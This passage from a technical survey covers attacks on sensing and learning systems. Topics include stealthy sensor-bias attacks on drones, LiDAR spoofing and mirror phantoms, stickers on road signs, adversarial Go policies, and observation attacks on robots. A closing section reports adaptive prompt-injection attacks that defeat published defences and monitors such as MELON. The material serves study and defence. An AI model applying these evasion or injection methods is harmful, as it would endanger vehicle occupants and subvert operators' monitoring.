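This calculation assumes that the monitor has the correct average reading for comparison. The drone with one altimeter doesn't, because its Kalman filter's predictions drift towards the false readings. A bias of 0.1σ (1 cm) therefore produces a total divergence of only 0.011, however long it lasts, so no detector can gain an advantage of more than about 11 percentage points. An error of 1 cm hardly matters at a height of 0.5 m, but larger biases can also go undetected. At a false-alarm probability of 1 in 10,000, the best detector would catch a constant bias of 0.2 m only about 23% of the time, even if it were given the bias's size and start time.

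Definitions of stealth differ in whether an attack must stay hidden however long the detector runs. Bai and colleagues, who study attacks on the control signal instead of the sensors, limit the rate at which evidence of an attack accumulates, so an attack can count as stealthy even if a detector would eventually catch it. Khazraei and Pajic limit the total evidence, so running the detector for longer doesn't help.

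### How far a hidden attack can move a machine

Khazraei and Pajic prove that an attacker who controls all of a machine's sensors can move it arbitrarily far while remaining arbitrarily hard to detect, if two conditions hold. The machine must be unstable by itself, like a pendulum balanced on its end, and its controller must make it stable. More precisely, two copies of the machine that start in slightly different states must drift apart without limit if they receive the same commands, but converge if each has its own working controller.

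The attacker feeds the controller readings from a fictitious machine that is behaving normally. At first, the real machine differs from it by a tiny offset. The controller keeps the fictitious machine on course, but nothing corrects the offset, which grows because the real machine is unstable. If it grows by 5% at each step, an offset of 1 mm becomes 1 m after 142 steps. The only evidence is a slight disturbance at the beginning, which dies away as the controller corrects it.

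An attacker can conceal the corruption better with little added delay. Starting with an offset 1,000 times smaller reduces the divergence about a millionfold but delays the damage by only another 142 steps.

In a simulation, this attack made a balanced pendulum fall over while the residuals looked the same as before. The attacker knew exactly how the pendulum moved and had access to its true state. With linear machines, the attacker only needs to know the matrices A and C. The attack also depends on noise, because without it a machine's readings would be completely predictable, and in theory a monitor could detect any change to them.

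Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic extend the analysis to machines that steer by camera. Their attacker replaces the images with ones that would be correct for the fictitious machine, which probably means tampering with the camera's software or its connection to the controller. The false images may differ greatly from the true ones, so a certificate against small changes to each pixel doesn't cover them. The researchers also find that, for nonlinear machines, a controller that settles faster makes the attack easier to hide, so an engineer who improves the controller for ordinary flying or driving may make this threat worse.

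If a linear machine is stable by itself, a hidden attack can move it only a limited distance. That can still be enough to push the machine out of the safe set if it operates close to the edge.

Position is a special case because a drone that drifts off course doesn't naturally return to it. In *Black-box Stealthy GPS Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Khazraei, Meng and Pajic, 2024), the attacker controls only the satellite positioning data and knows nothing about the drone's design. The other sensors measure the drone's tilt and rotation, so they can't reveal a slow, false drift in its reported position. A simulated drone flew around a square with sides of 100 m and finished 10 m from its intended endpoint, while its own position estimate showed it on course. Two standard detectors, one of which added up small deviations over time, raised alarms about as often as they did without an attack.

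The drone above the roof has the same weakness. If its altimeter's error rises steadily from zero to 0.5 m over 42 minutes, the drone sinks onto the roof. The total divergence is about 0.01, so even the best detector would have an advantage of only 10 percentage points.

For linear machines, Khazraei and Pajic also show that the attacker must find at least one unstable motion and control every sensor that responds to it, because a single uncorrupted sensor that responds to the motion would eventually contradict the others. Noticing an attack therefore takes fewer good sensors than correcting it. An attacker who controls q sensors can stay unnoticed only if the harmful change shows up on at most q sensors, but can leave the monitor unable to decide what is true with a change that shows up on as many as 2q.

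### What defenders can do

The simplest response is to test the monitor's existing readings better. Dong and Teixeira look for the constant bias that is hardest to detect among those that do a given amount of harm, then choose the filter's gain to make that bias as detectable as possible. They prove that the ordinary Kalman gain is the best choice for the moment the attack begins, whichever sensors are under attack. For one step later and for the long run, they need approximate methods to find a better gain. Their design is for constant biases in linear systems, so it doesn't address an attacker who feeds the controller readings from a fictitious machine. The bound on ε-stealthy attacks also applies to every possible test, so no analysis of the readings will reveal an attack if they contain almost no evidence of it.

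Watermarking creates new evidence by adding a small, secret, random signal to the controller's commands and checking whether the sensors show the machine responding to it. An attacker who replays old readings will fail this check, because those readings contain the response to an old signal. As Al-Eryani points out, this works only if the monitor controls some of the commands. The added signal also disturbs the machine slightly all the time. More seriously, some attackers add an offset to live readings instead of replacing them, as in Khazraei and Pajic's attack on linear machines. The response to the watermark then reaches the monitor intact, so the attack passes the check.

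An attacker's imperfect knowledge of the system may also help defenders. The two-channel attack on the phone network requires an exact model of the network. When Al-Eryani gave the attacker a model with random errors of 1%, traces of the attack appeared on uncorrupted channels, and the monitor could detect it in 92% of trials, compared with 76% when the errors were 0.5%. This is useful extra protection but a poor basis for a guarantee, because an attacker can improve its model by watching the network, and the satellite attack on the drone needed no model.

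Sensors that the attacker can't reach help more than any of these measures, as the base-station counters showed. For a linear machine, one protected sensor that responds to every unstable motion is enough to rule out the hidden attack that Khazraei and Pajic describe. The sensor doesn't have to be accurate, because the offset keeps growing until it stands out from the noise. A noisier sensor just gives a later warning. A drone that relies on satellite positioning would need a protected sensor that measures position another way, such as a camera that recognises landmarks, because another satellite receiver might accept the same forged signal.

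Sensor channels are often only partly protected. For example, a base station may correctly calculate an average from handset reports that an attacker has chosen. Al-Eryani limits how far the attacker can shift each such channel. In one simulated network, the monitor could tolerate a shift of up to about 0.13 in every handset channel at once, on a scale where 1 means overload. An operator can write that figure into a specification, but would then have to show that handsets can't shift the average any further. Protecting a sensor also doesn't stop an attacker from changing the scene it measures.

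## Semantic manipulation: false content in a well-formed observation

In semantic manipulation, the change in an observation's content matters, not the size of the numerical change. A driverless car may detect an object that isn't there, miss a real one, or misread something, such as a speed limit or its own position. The observation still looks normal. For example, a photograph of a stop sign with a sticker on it passes any check on file format or pixel range.

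### Why size is a poor measure

A photograph of a stop sign, 224 by 224 pixels, is made up of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. If the sun comes out and every number rises by 0.2, the L2 norm of the change is 0.2 × √150,528, or about 78, yet a person reads the sign as easily as before. Suppose an attacker instead puts a sticker on the sign that covers 20 by 20 pixels, less than 1% of the picture. This might hide the sign, but even if every number under the sticker changes by the maximum of 1, the L2 norm is only √1,200, or about 35, less than half that of the harmless change in brightness.

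A size limit large enough to include the sticker also includes edits that change the sign's meaning. Turning a 25 mph sign into a 45 mph sign changes one digit, perhaps 10 by 15 pixels, for an L2 change of at most 21. A network with a certificate of radius 35 for the first sign would have to classify the second as 25 mph too. No radius is right here, because some changes that should alter the answer are smaller than others that shouldn't.

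### Forged signals, placed objects and true reports

Authentication may look like the obvious remedy for false content, but its usefulness depends on how the attacker produces that content.

*Spoofing* relies on a forged signal. LiDAR, which measures distances by timing laser pulses that bounce off objects, is vulnerable because it may accept a stronger pulse from someone else's laser. Some newer LiDARs mark their own pulses to recognise them, a technique called pulse fingerprinting. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* that the mark is probably the interval between two consecutive pulses, which an attacker can match by chance. A more complex mark would need more laser power, which might harm people's eyes and would leave less power for measuring distant objects. Fingerprinting therefore makes LiDAR signals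 harder to forge but does not rule forgery out. Spoofing also includes forged satellite-navigation signals, which affect aircraft as well.

A *placed object* is a real thing that misleads a sensor that is working correctly. Suppose a LiDAR pulse travels 5 m to a mirror and another 3 m to a wall, then returns the same way. The sensor correctly times the 16 m round trip, which gives a distance of 8 m. But the software treats the path as straight, so it places the wall 3 m behind the mirror, where there is nothing. The pulse came from the car's own laser, so it would pass a fingerprint check. Text planted on a web page to mislead an AI assistant is similar, since the page can be genuine.

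With an *induced condition*, the reading and its interpretation are both accurate, but the attacker has caused the state being reported. Al-Eryani calls this attacker, such as the phone owners who create poor radio conditions, the *truthful adversary*. Al-Eryani contrasts them with the attackers studied by Alimohammadi and colleagues, who forge readings in the same kind of network. A learned detector caught 62% to 99% of those forgeries, depending on how much the attacker exaggerated the values. Forgery detectors and authentication checks don't catch a truthful adversary, because the readings aren't forged.

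Al-Eryani's theorems about corrupted channels don't cover this attacker, who doesn't corrupt any channels. The safety switch should still contain the attack if the fallback can handle whatever the attacker does to the network, because the monitor receives the true load and can hand over control in time. A safety proof should therefore treat a condition the attacker induces as a disturbance, like a gust of wind, since a limit on sensor error doesn't cover it.

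### Stickers on commercial cars

Most experiments with altered road signs have used research models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried three published attacks on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. Each attack uses a printed sticker to hide a sign from the recognition software. The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers on two publicly available networks and hoped the effect would carry over.

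The team drove the cars past stop signs and 25 mph signs on a rooftop car park at 5 mph, on sunny afternoons. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three speed limits, which gave five functions to attack. With three attacks and two design networks, there were 30 combinations, and the team ran each three times. An attack succeeded if the car didn't display the sign when the driver needed it. Without stickers, the cars displayed every sign.

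Two combinations succeeded all three times, both by hiding the stop sign from the same car. The other 28 never succeeded, so the overall attack success rate was 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred between models. Their reported rates were also poor predictors of which attacks would work. One of the successful attacks had a reported rate of 18.9%, while the attack with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, failed on every car.

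Three runs are few, since an attack that works 60% of the time would still fail three times in a row in about one case in 16. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but this counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested one model from each of four brands.

Part of the explanation may be that three of the four cars kept signs in memory. The researchers showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. These three cars had retained the sign, and they cleared a stop sign from the display only after passing its position. Such a memory makes it harder to hide a sign but easier to invent one. Suppose a car has m chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and the attack works on each with probability x, independently of the others. Then

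chance of hiding a real sign = xᵐ

chance of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, the attacker has a 3% chance of hiding a sign and a 97% chance of creating one. Wang and colleagues applied a version of these formulas to attacks on research models whose details the attacker knew. One attack hid the stop sign in 57% of camera frames on average, but they estimated that it had less than a 7% chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach. For another pair of attacks, the estimates were 45% for hiding a sign and 88% for creating one.

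Memory can't fully explain the results on the cars. The only car without memory resisted every attack, and the car that missed the stop sign had it. Each combination also gave the same result on all three runs, which suggests that the chances within an approach aren't independent either. Wang and colleagues call memory a potential major factor, but they can't inspect the manufacturers' software to check. They didn't test false signs on the cars, although their formulas suggest that memory would make those attacks easier.

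### Phantoms and missing objects in LiDAR data

Before the experiments by Sato and colleagues, nobody had demonstrated LiDAR spoofing on a target moving faster than 5 km/h relative to the attacker, or from more than 15 m away. Their roadside device could aim at a car doing 60 km/h from 110 m away. At that speed, its success rate for hiding an object was at least 96% until the car was 20 m away, which they give as the braking distance. A second version, designed for LiDARs with pulse fingerprinting, removed over 96% of the points in the target area on all three commercial sensors they tested. The attacker needed a straight, flat road and had to know the sensor's height. The second version also required some knowledge of when the sensor scans each direction.

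In a separate test, a vehicle controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving system, failed to detect a mock parked car and crashed into it. Sato and colleagues say on their project page that they ran this type of attack at 5 km/h to avoid damage. They showed that the attack works at road speed and that a hidden object can cause a crash, but in separate tests.

Spoofing can also make a vehicle misjudge its own position. In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) caused position errors of more than 4.2 m, wider than a typical lane, in three popular localization programs. They assumed that the vehicle followed a fixed route, as a driverless bus might, and used only LiDAR to find its position. A newer attack, *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026), also works in cities and indoors, where many distinctive surfaces had often defeated earlier attempts. The same paper's defence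 compares the LiDAR position with one calculated from inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. It detected the spoofing and reduced the position error.

An attacker can get a similar result without a laser. Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DisorientLiDAR*, covered objects along a route with material that absorbs infrared light, which removed landmarks from the scan. Scan-matching programs became less accurate, and hiding a few important regions made Autoware's position estimate drift. The attacker needs no electronics but must know the route and the localization method to choose the landmarks.

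Mirrors are even cheaper and require less knowledge of the car. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) placed a 60 by 40 cm mirror between a stationary car and a traffic cone 4 m in front of it. The cone disappeared from the LiDAR data in both ten-second recordings at each of the four mirror angles they tried. A moving car would still have reached the mirror, which is also an obstacle.

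The researchers created a phantom with up to six mirror tiles costing about $60 in total. Autoware's detector labelled the phantom a car with 65% confidence when they used four tiles and 74% when they used six. When Autoware drove towards the tiles at 8 km/h, the car stopped for the phantom in every successful attack. At one mirror angle the phantom appeared suddenly at close range and caused an abrupt stop, while at another the car stopped well before the turn.

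Unnecessary braking is dangerous mainly because of the traffic behind. Yahia and colleagues simulated this with a second car, which hit the first in all three mirror arrangements they report. Those collisions depend on how they programmed the second car to react. As a defence, they fitted a thermal camera. It showed the mirror used to hide an object as a cool rectangle on the warm road, and it showed no separate heat source where the LiDAR detected a phantom object. Such a camera is less useful on hot days, when objects and the road have similar temperatures.

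Physical tests like these cover few detectors. Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, simulated spoofing in recordings from 195 real drives by Waymo's vehicles and tested nine object detectors. They added phantom cars made from real LiDAR points, or removed points around a real car at rates taken from the experiments of Sato and colleagues. These are the results for four of the detectors:

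| Detector | Accuracy score on normal data | Accepted a phantom | Missed a real car, 90% of nearby points gone | Missed a real car, all nearby points gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 65.7 | 32% | 77% | 100% |
| LoGoNet | 68.6 | 37% | 68% | 100% |
| MSF-8f | 74.4 | 54% | 54% | 99% |
| PTT | 74.9 | 50% | 50% | 99% |

Detectors that did better on normal data tended to miss fewer real cars when some LiDAR points remained, but they accepted more phantoms. When all the points were gone, every detector in the table missed nearly every car, including LoGoNet, which also uses a camera. LoGoNet also accepted more phantoms than CenterPoint. Adding a camera evidently doesn't protect a detector unless the software uses the images to check the LiDAR data.

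These figures depend on the scoring, which counted a detection only if the detector's box closely matched the car's true outline. A car that was detected but poorly outlined was therefore scored as missed, although a real vehicle might still have braked. For the same reason, the phantom figures leave out phantoms that were detected but poorly outlined. Zhang and colleagues haven't yet confirmed the ranking with real spoofing equipment.

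The researchers suspect that the weakness to phantoms comes from training. Developers often add training examples by pasting cars from one LiDAR scan into others. A pasted car may be physically impossible, for instance because another object should block the view of it, so a detector trained on such scenes may learn to accept spoofed cars too. To investigate, they gave one detector a memory of which spaces it predicted would be occupied. It then missed slightly fewer real cars but accepted more phantoms in five of six settings. This is consistent with their explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of the pasted cars.

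### From a false reading to an accident

A false detection causes harm only if the rest of the driving software fails to filter it out. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, ground robots and drones, and maps how each type of error could pass from the sensor to the vehicle's behaviour, including the conditions required at each step. For example, hiding an object from LiDAR leads to a collision only if the car relies mainly on LiDAR when its sensors disagree, and making a car misread a sign works only if it has no map that records the sign.

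They identify two ways a phantom vehicle can cause sudden braking. The first is to create a phantom within 5 m of the car, which remains difficult with modern sensors. The second is to create a moving phantom further away. If the attacker can maintain it over many frames, the tracking software treats it as a vehicle, the prediction software extends its path into the car's lane, and the planner brakes. Testing only whether an attacker can place a phantom directly in front of the car would miss the second route.

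The diagrams show which routes are possible but not how likely each one is. Two experts drew them for each attack, settled their differences by discussion, and then revised them with feedback from 15 others. The review leaves out cars in which a single neural network does all the driving, so its conclusions may not apply to them.

These conditions are the best argument that semantic attacks are too hard to matter in practice. The attacker may need a fixed route, a suitable road, a particular sensor and a car that ignores its other sensors. Wang and colleagues found that 28 of 30 sticker combinations failed on real cars. The two that worked only removed a sign from the driver's display, and a driver watching the road may still recognise a stop sign with a sticker on it.

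But the average of 6.67% applies to an attacker who picks a car, a sign and a sticker at random. Someone who can rent the same model can try all six stickers and keep one that works. With stickers chosen this way, the attack defeated one of the five functions, and it did so on every run, so its failures on the other three cars are little reassurance to the manufacturer of the affected car.

The low test speed may also have made hiding attacks look harder than they are. Suppose a car with a sign memory can detect a sign from 30 m away and has one chance each second. At 5 mph it has about 13 chances, while at 25 mph it has about three. A sticker that prevents detection 90% of the time on each chance would hide the sign from the slow car about 25% of the time and from the faster one about 73% of the time. This assumes that the chances are independent and that speed doesn't change how well the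 sticker works, which nobody has tested on these cars.

The commercial tests partly support the objection. A published sticker probably won't fool a car chosen at random, and claims that a few stickers can blind most cars are wrong. But the tests don't justify leaving semantic manipulation out of a safety guarantee for a particular model, because an attacker can also choose which model to attack.

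### Certificates for brightness, rotation and stickers

Because the size of a pixel change is a poor measure of semantic change, researchers have tried to certify semantic changes directly. They describe a change by a few parameters, such as a rotation angle, a shift in brightness or the size of a sticker. A certificate proves that a network's answer stays the same for every parameter value within a stated range.

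A very simple sign detector illustrates the difference. It computes

score = average brightness of the sign − average brightness of its surroundings − 0.1

and reports a sign if the score is positive. Suppose every pixel of the sign is 0.7 and every pixel around it is 0.4, so the score is 0.2.

- *Separate pixel changes.* If each pixel can change by up to ε, the worst case darkens the sign and brightens the surroundings, which lowers the score by 2ε. The detector has a certificate for any ε below 0.1.
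- *A uniform change in brightness.* Adding the same amount to every pixel leaves the score at 0.2. The certificate covers every shift from −0.4 to +0.3, beyond which some pixels would pass the limits of 0 and 1.
- *A sticker on the sign.* The most harmful sticker is completely black. If it covers a share f of the sign, the score is 0.7 × (1 − f) − 0.5, which is positive as long as f is below about 0.286. The certificate covers any sticker on up to 28% of the sign, whatever its pattern or position.

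These guarantees are much more useful than a pixel limit of 0.1, but they are easy to get around. A black sticker on 30% of the sign hides it. A black sticker on 25% also hides it if bright light raises the brightness of the sign to 1.0 and of the surroundings to 0.7. The sticker stays black, so the score is 0.75 − 0.7 − 0.1 = −0.05. Each change is within its own certificate, but neither certificate covers the combination. An attacker could also leave the sign alone and put a pale board behind it. If this raises the brightness of the surroundings to 0.65, the score is again −0.05.

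Real networks need more elaborate proofs. One approach divides a parameter's range into small intervals and bounds the network's output on each. This is practical for one or two parameters, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Splitting one parameter into 200 intervals requires 200 calculations, and splitting three this way requires 8 million.

Randomized smoothing can also work on a parameter such as brightness. The system shifts the brightness of each whole copy of the image by a random amount before taking the vote. With the noise level and vote shares of the earlier example, the radius is again 0.32, but it now applies to a shift of every pixel at once, which for the 224 by 224 photograph is an L2 distance of about 124. The proof assumes that no pixel reaches its limit. Rotation is harder because software has to estimate new pixel values each time it turns an image. Two turns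 of 5° therefore don't give exactly the same picture as one turn of 10°, and the proof has to allow for the difference.

A network can defend against stickers by classifying narrow strips of the picture separately and taking a vote. Suppose it classifies 224 overlapping vertical strips, each 20 pixels wide. A sticker 20 pixels wide touches at most 39 strips. Changing all 39 votes could reduce the winner's lead by 78, so if the lead is more than 78, no sticker of that width can change the result. However, each strip contains little information, which tends to make the system less accurate on unaltered images.

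A moving car also has a problem because the certificate's limit on sticker size is in pixels, and a sticker covers more pixels as the car approaches. A sticker that is 20 pixels wide from 30 m away is about 60 pixels wide from 10 m. It then touches 79 strips, and the required lead rises to more than 158 of the 224 votes. Remembering signs helps, because one certified detection from far away is enough to stop a sticker of that size from hiding the sign. But a single false detection would also stay in memory, so the car would have to be right every time to resist false signs.

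A guarantee against changes in brightness, rotation or sticker size doesn't protect a car from a well-made counterfeit stop sign, however large the changes it covers. The network correctly classifies the counterfeit as a stop sign, and a certificate would only confirm that classification. The car would need information from outside the picture, such as a map, to detect that the sign doesn't belong there. But a map check that rejects every unlisted sign would also reject a genuine temporary stop sign at roadworks.

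## Strategic manipulation: opponents who adapt to the agent

An attacker who rents a car, tries six stickers on it and keeps the one that works is already adapting to the agent. A strategic adversary does this systematically, sometimes over many steps that each look harmless.

### Who chooses last

Developers often test a defence on a list of known attacks, collected before the defence existed. Let A₀ be such a list and A the set of all attacks that the threat model permits. Passing the test and withstanding a strategic adversary are then different claims:

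> *Fixed test set:* for every attack in A₀, the agent stays in S.

> *Strategic adversary:* for every attack in A, including any that the attacker designs after studying the agent, the agent stays in S.

A system that withstands every attack in A also passes the test, because A contains A₀, but a system can pass the test and still fail against other attacks in A. For example, a filter might block 1,000 known malicious messages by comparing each incoming message with stored copies. It gets a perfect score on those messages, but an attacker who changes one word gets past it every time.

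A developer could catch this flaw by holding back some of the messages and testing the filter on those. The result would be evidence about how the filter handles new messages from the same source, much as conformal prediction covers new runs under the same conditions. It would not cover an attacker who has studied the filter, because that attacker's messages don't come from the same source.

The order of play matters even if every attack has an answer. Compare two statements, where π is a defence and a is an attack:

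> ∀a ∃π: π stops a (every attack has some defence that stops it)

> ∃π ∀a: π stops a (a single defence stops every attack)

In rock-paper-scissors, any throw can be beaten, but no single throw beats both of the others, so a player who must commit first loses to an opponent who sees the throw. Developers who patch each attack as it appears show that each can be countered separately, but a deployed agent needs one defence that works against all of them. A rock-paper-scissors player can lose less often by throwing at random, which loses only a third of the time even if the opponent knows the method. Most deployed agents, however, follow one fixed policy that an attacker can practise against.

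An attacker who plans over 30 steps, with ten options at each, has 10³⁰ possible plans, so any test set can cover only a tiny share of them. A filter that inspects each step separately may also miss an attack because no single step looks wrong.

### Go programs and their worst opponents

The adversary in the state-adversarial decision process also plans ahead, but it needs to tamper with observations, which an opponent in the board game Go can't do. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to surround territory and capture the other's stones. A Go program receives the exact position of every stone, so the sensor error e is always zero. The opponent can affect the program only by changing the true state x through legal moves.

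In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained programs to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. (A different Wang led the road-sign tests in the previous section.) The attacking programs could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read its weights. Go programs usually learn by playing against themselves, but these played against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from their own moves, so that they would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. They started against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as they began to win.

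The first opponent won 99.9% of games against KataGo when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead. Training it took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points.

The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and trained a new opponent against the patched program. This opponent lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and captured the whole ring. It won all 1,048 games against the patched program when that program played without look-ahead. It won over 97% of games against the original KataGo when KataGo examined enough positions per move to be much stronger than any human. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, the opponent still won 72% of games. Training the opponent took less than 14% of the computing used to train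 KataGo.

Both opponents play Go badly and lose to amateurs. KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs, who beat the adversary, which beats KataGo. These players can't be ranked on a single scale of strength, so KataGo's results against people didn't reveal the weakness. Self-play didn't reveal it either, although it pits the program against an opponent that is trying to win. Wang and colleagues expected self-play to remove the weaknesses that are easy to find, but this one evidently survived. Human experts have since learned the ring strategy and can use it to beat several top programs without a computer's help.

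The obvious reply is that nobody had designed KataGo to resist such attacks. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, therefore tested three defences:

- *Studying the attack.* From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from positions with rings. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary. With further training against the defended program, that adversary's win rate went from 0% to 92%, using 8% of the computing spent on the defence. Another newly trained opponent won 91% of games with an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. The developer added both attacks to the training. A further opponent still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, which was examining 65,536 positions per move.
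- *An arms race.* The researchers alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. The final defender beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds, but the last adversary beat it in 42% of games at 65,536 positions per move. A separate opponent that had never met the intermediate defenders won 81% of games at 512 positions per move, for less than 5% of the defender's computing.
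- *A different network.* KataGo uses a type of network designed for images, which might have explained its trouble with rings. The researchers trained a professional-level program on another type, a vision transformer, and ring attacks beat that as well.

The defences had some effect. The program from the arms race was harder to beat than the original when it searched deeply, and the separate opponent became less effective as the search grew. But most successful attacks were new versions of the ring strategy, with differences in size or shape that a person would barely notice. The programs didn't learn to handle rings in general from training on particular ones.

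Go should have been an easy case, as Tseng and colleagues point out. The programs play far better than people, the rules allow few moves at each turn, and resisting attacks doesn't conflict with playing well. The main argument against generalising from Go is that the attackers could practise without limit against a frozen copy of the program, which an operator might be able to prevent. That would make attacks harder, but perhaps not hard enough, since the original ring adversary also beat other superhuman programs it had never trained against.

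Tseng and colleagues propose measuring robustness partly by how much computing an attacker needs to train a winning opponent. Saying that an attacker won 81% of games with 5% as much computing as the defender is more useful than giving the defence's win rate against last year's attack, because it describes an attacker who adapts to the finished defence. The 5% is only an upper limit on the computing needed, since someone may find a more efficient method.

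### Random and chosen errors in a robot's observations

Go has no sensor errors to compare. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison using robots whose controllers are trained by safe reinforcement learning. In this method, a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards while keeping safety violations below a limit.

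They ran simulated cars and drones for up to 300 steps and counted the steps that broke a safety rule, such as leaving a corridor or exceeding a speed limit. Random and chosen errors had the same limit of 0.1 on each number in the observation. These are the average numbers of unsafe steps:

| Errors | Car, circle | Car, corridor | Drone, circle | Drone, corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
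| Random | 39.1 | 34.0 | 11.7 | 128.8 |
| Chosen | 100.7 | 70.2 | 68.8 | 267.1 |

In this test, the attacker could calculate how the controller's output would respond to each change. The errors it chose did two to six times as much harm as random ones. But when the researchers scrambled the attacker's estimate of which states were dangerous, its chosen errors harmed the drone in the corridor less than random ones did.

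In the main experiments, the attacker had no access to the controller. It had 20 recordings of safe runs, from which it estimated what the controller normally avoids, and it could practise the task by itself. The errors it chose caused more unsafe behaviour than random ones in 12 of 15 combinations of task and error limit. For the drone in the corridor at a limit of 0.1, they caused only about 66 unsafe steps, roughly half as many as random errors did, because the attacker had a poor model of that controller. The worst case is still at least as bad as random errors, since an attacker can use random errors too.

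The contrast was much sharper on a real robot driving around an indoor track. Its controller receives 130 numbers, of which 128 summarise the camera image and the others give its speed and turning rate. The attacker altered these numbers inside the software, not by misleading the camera. The unsafe share below includes the steps that the robot couldn't drive because it had already left the track:

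| Errors, up to 0.1 per number | Runs that left the track | Unsafe share of steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 | 9.0% |
| Random | 0 of 5 | 8.0% |
| Chosen, without access to the controller | 17 of 19 | 65.2% |
| Chosen, with access to the controller | 5 of 5 | 81.9% |

Five runs with random errors are weak evidence by themselves. When the researchers doubled the limit to 0.2, the robot left the track in all nine runs with chosen errors and in none of the nine with random errors. Across both sets, the robot stayed on the track in all 14 runs with random errors, which makes a true exit rate above about 19% unlikely.

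A large difference between chosen and random errors is expected when a controller has many inputs. If its output were a sum of 130 equally important numbers, the worst error within the limit would shift it about 20 times as far as a typical random error. But random errors did considerable harm in the simulations and none on the robot, so no fixed safety factor converts a result for random noise into one for chosen errors.

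Training with errors protected controllers better against random errors than against errors chosen by an attacker. On the car's circular course, an ordinary controller spent about 48 steps in danger under random errors and 97 under chosen ones. Three controllers trained with random or adversarial errors spent at most 15 steps in danger under random errors, but still spent 65 to 72 under chosen ones. In the drone's corridor, training with random noise increased the steps in danger under attack from about 66 to 259.

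A penalty on changes in the controller's output, similar to the one Zhang and colleagues used for the walking figure, worked much better. The best version reduced the car's count from 97 to 0.8, although an attacker with access to that controller raised it to 7.5. Penalised controllers also performed worse at their tasks, and in the drone's corridor the normal reward fell from 1,137 to 553.

An operator who watches only how well a robot does its job might miss such an attack. In a simulated road test, the strongest chosen errors reduced the reward by 4% but raised the average number of unsafe steps from 0.01 to about 12.

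### Prompt injection and the defences that failed

Strategic adversaries can attack assistants built on language models through *prompt injection*, planting text in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to make it follow their instructions. The agent receives the text exactly as written, so the attack doesn't depend on sensor error. Researchers report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts or test scenarios in which a particular attacker succeeds.

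In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to make a model break its rules. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues tailored their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Their automated attacks repeatedly try a text, score the result and use the score to improve the next attempt.

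Two of the defences add instructions that help the model tell the user's request from the material it is reading. Attacks from a standard collection succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but tailored attacks succeeded over 95% of the time. Another defence, MetaSecAlign, trains the model on examples of attacks. Standard attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time and tailored attacks 96% of the time. The other four defences are separate programs that scan text for attacks. Tailored attacks beat three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time.

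Tests of a defence called MELON show how much the attacker's knowledge matters. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different, secret request. If the agent takes the same actions, MELON raises an alarm, since those actions must come from the text the agent read and not from the user. An automated attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about this check and 95% of the time when the attacker knew how it worked.

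Nasr and colleagues held a contest for human attackers with more than 500 participants. On a selection of scenarios where the standard attacks never worked, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and many real attackers will be less determined. The researchers accept that scanners are useful against unsophisticated attacks, but they object to treating a low score on a fixed list of attacks as evidence of security. In their view, testing can't prove that a defence is robust, and evaluators can at most try hard to break it and fail.

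### Why an attack success rate is not a noise rate

Developers of language models now publish tests with adaptive attackers in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic used an adaptive attack program from the security firm Gray Swan for its February 2026 card on Claude Opus 4.6. In one setting, the model operated a computer through its screen, with extended reasoning on and no extra safeguards. A single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the attacker achieved 78.6% of its goals within 200 attempts at each.

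If the attempts were independent, like the errors of a noisy sensor, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p = 0.178, the chance of at least one success would reach 79% after eight attempts. The chance of a goal surviving 200 attempts would be about 1 in 10¹⁷, yet more than a fifth of the goals survived.

The formula fails because p varies between goals. The percentages in the card fit a test in which the attacker achieved 11 of 14 goals, and 14 is the number Anthropic gives for its later computer-use tests. Suppose each of those 11 goals had a success rate of 22.7% per attempt and the other three had a rate of zero. The average would be 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200, as reported. The true rates surely vary more than that, but any variation between goals lowers the average result below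 the formula's prediction. An attacker who learns from failures raises it, but in this test the differences between goals clearly had the larger effect.

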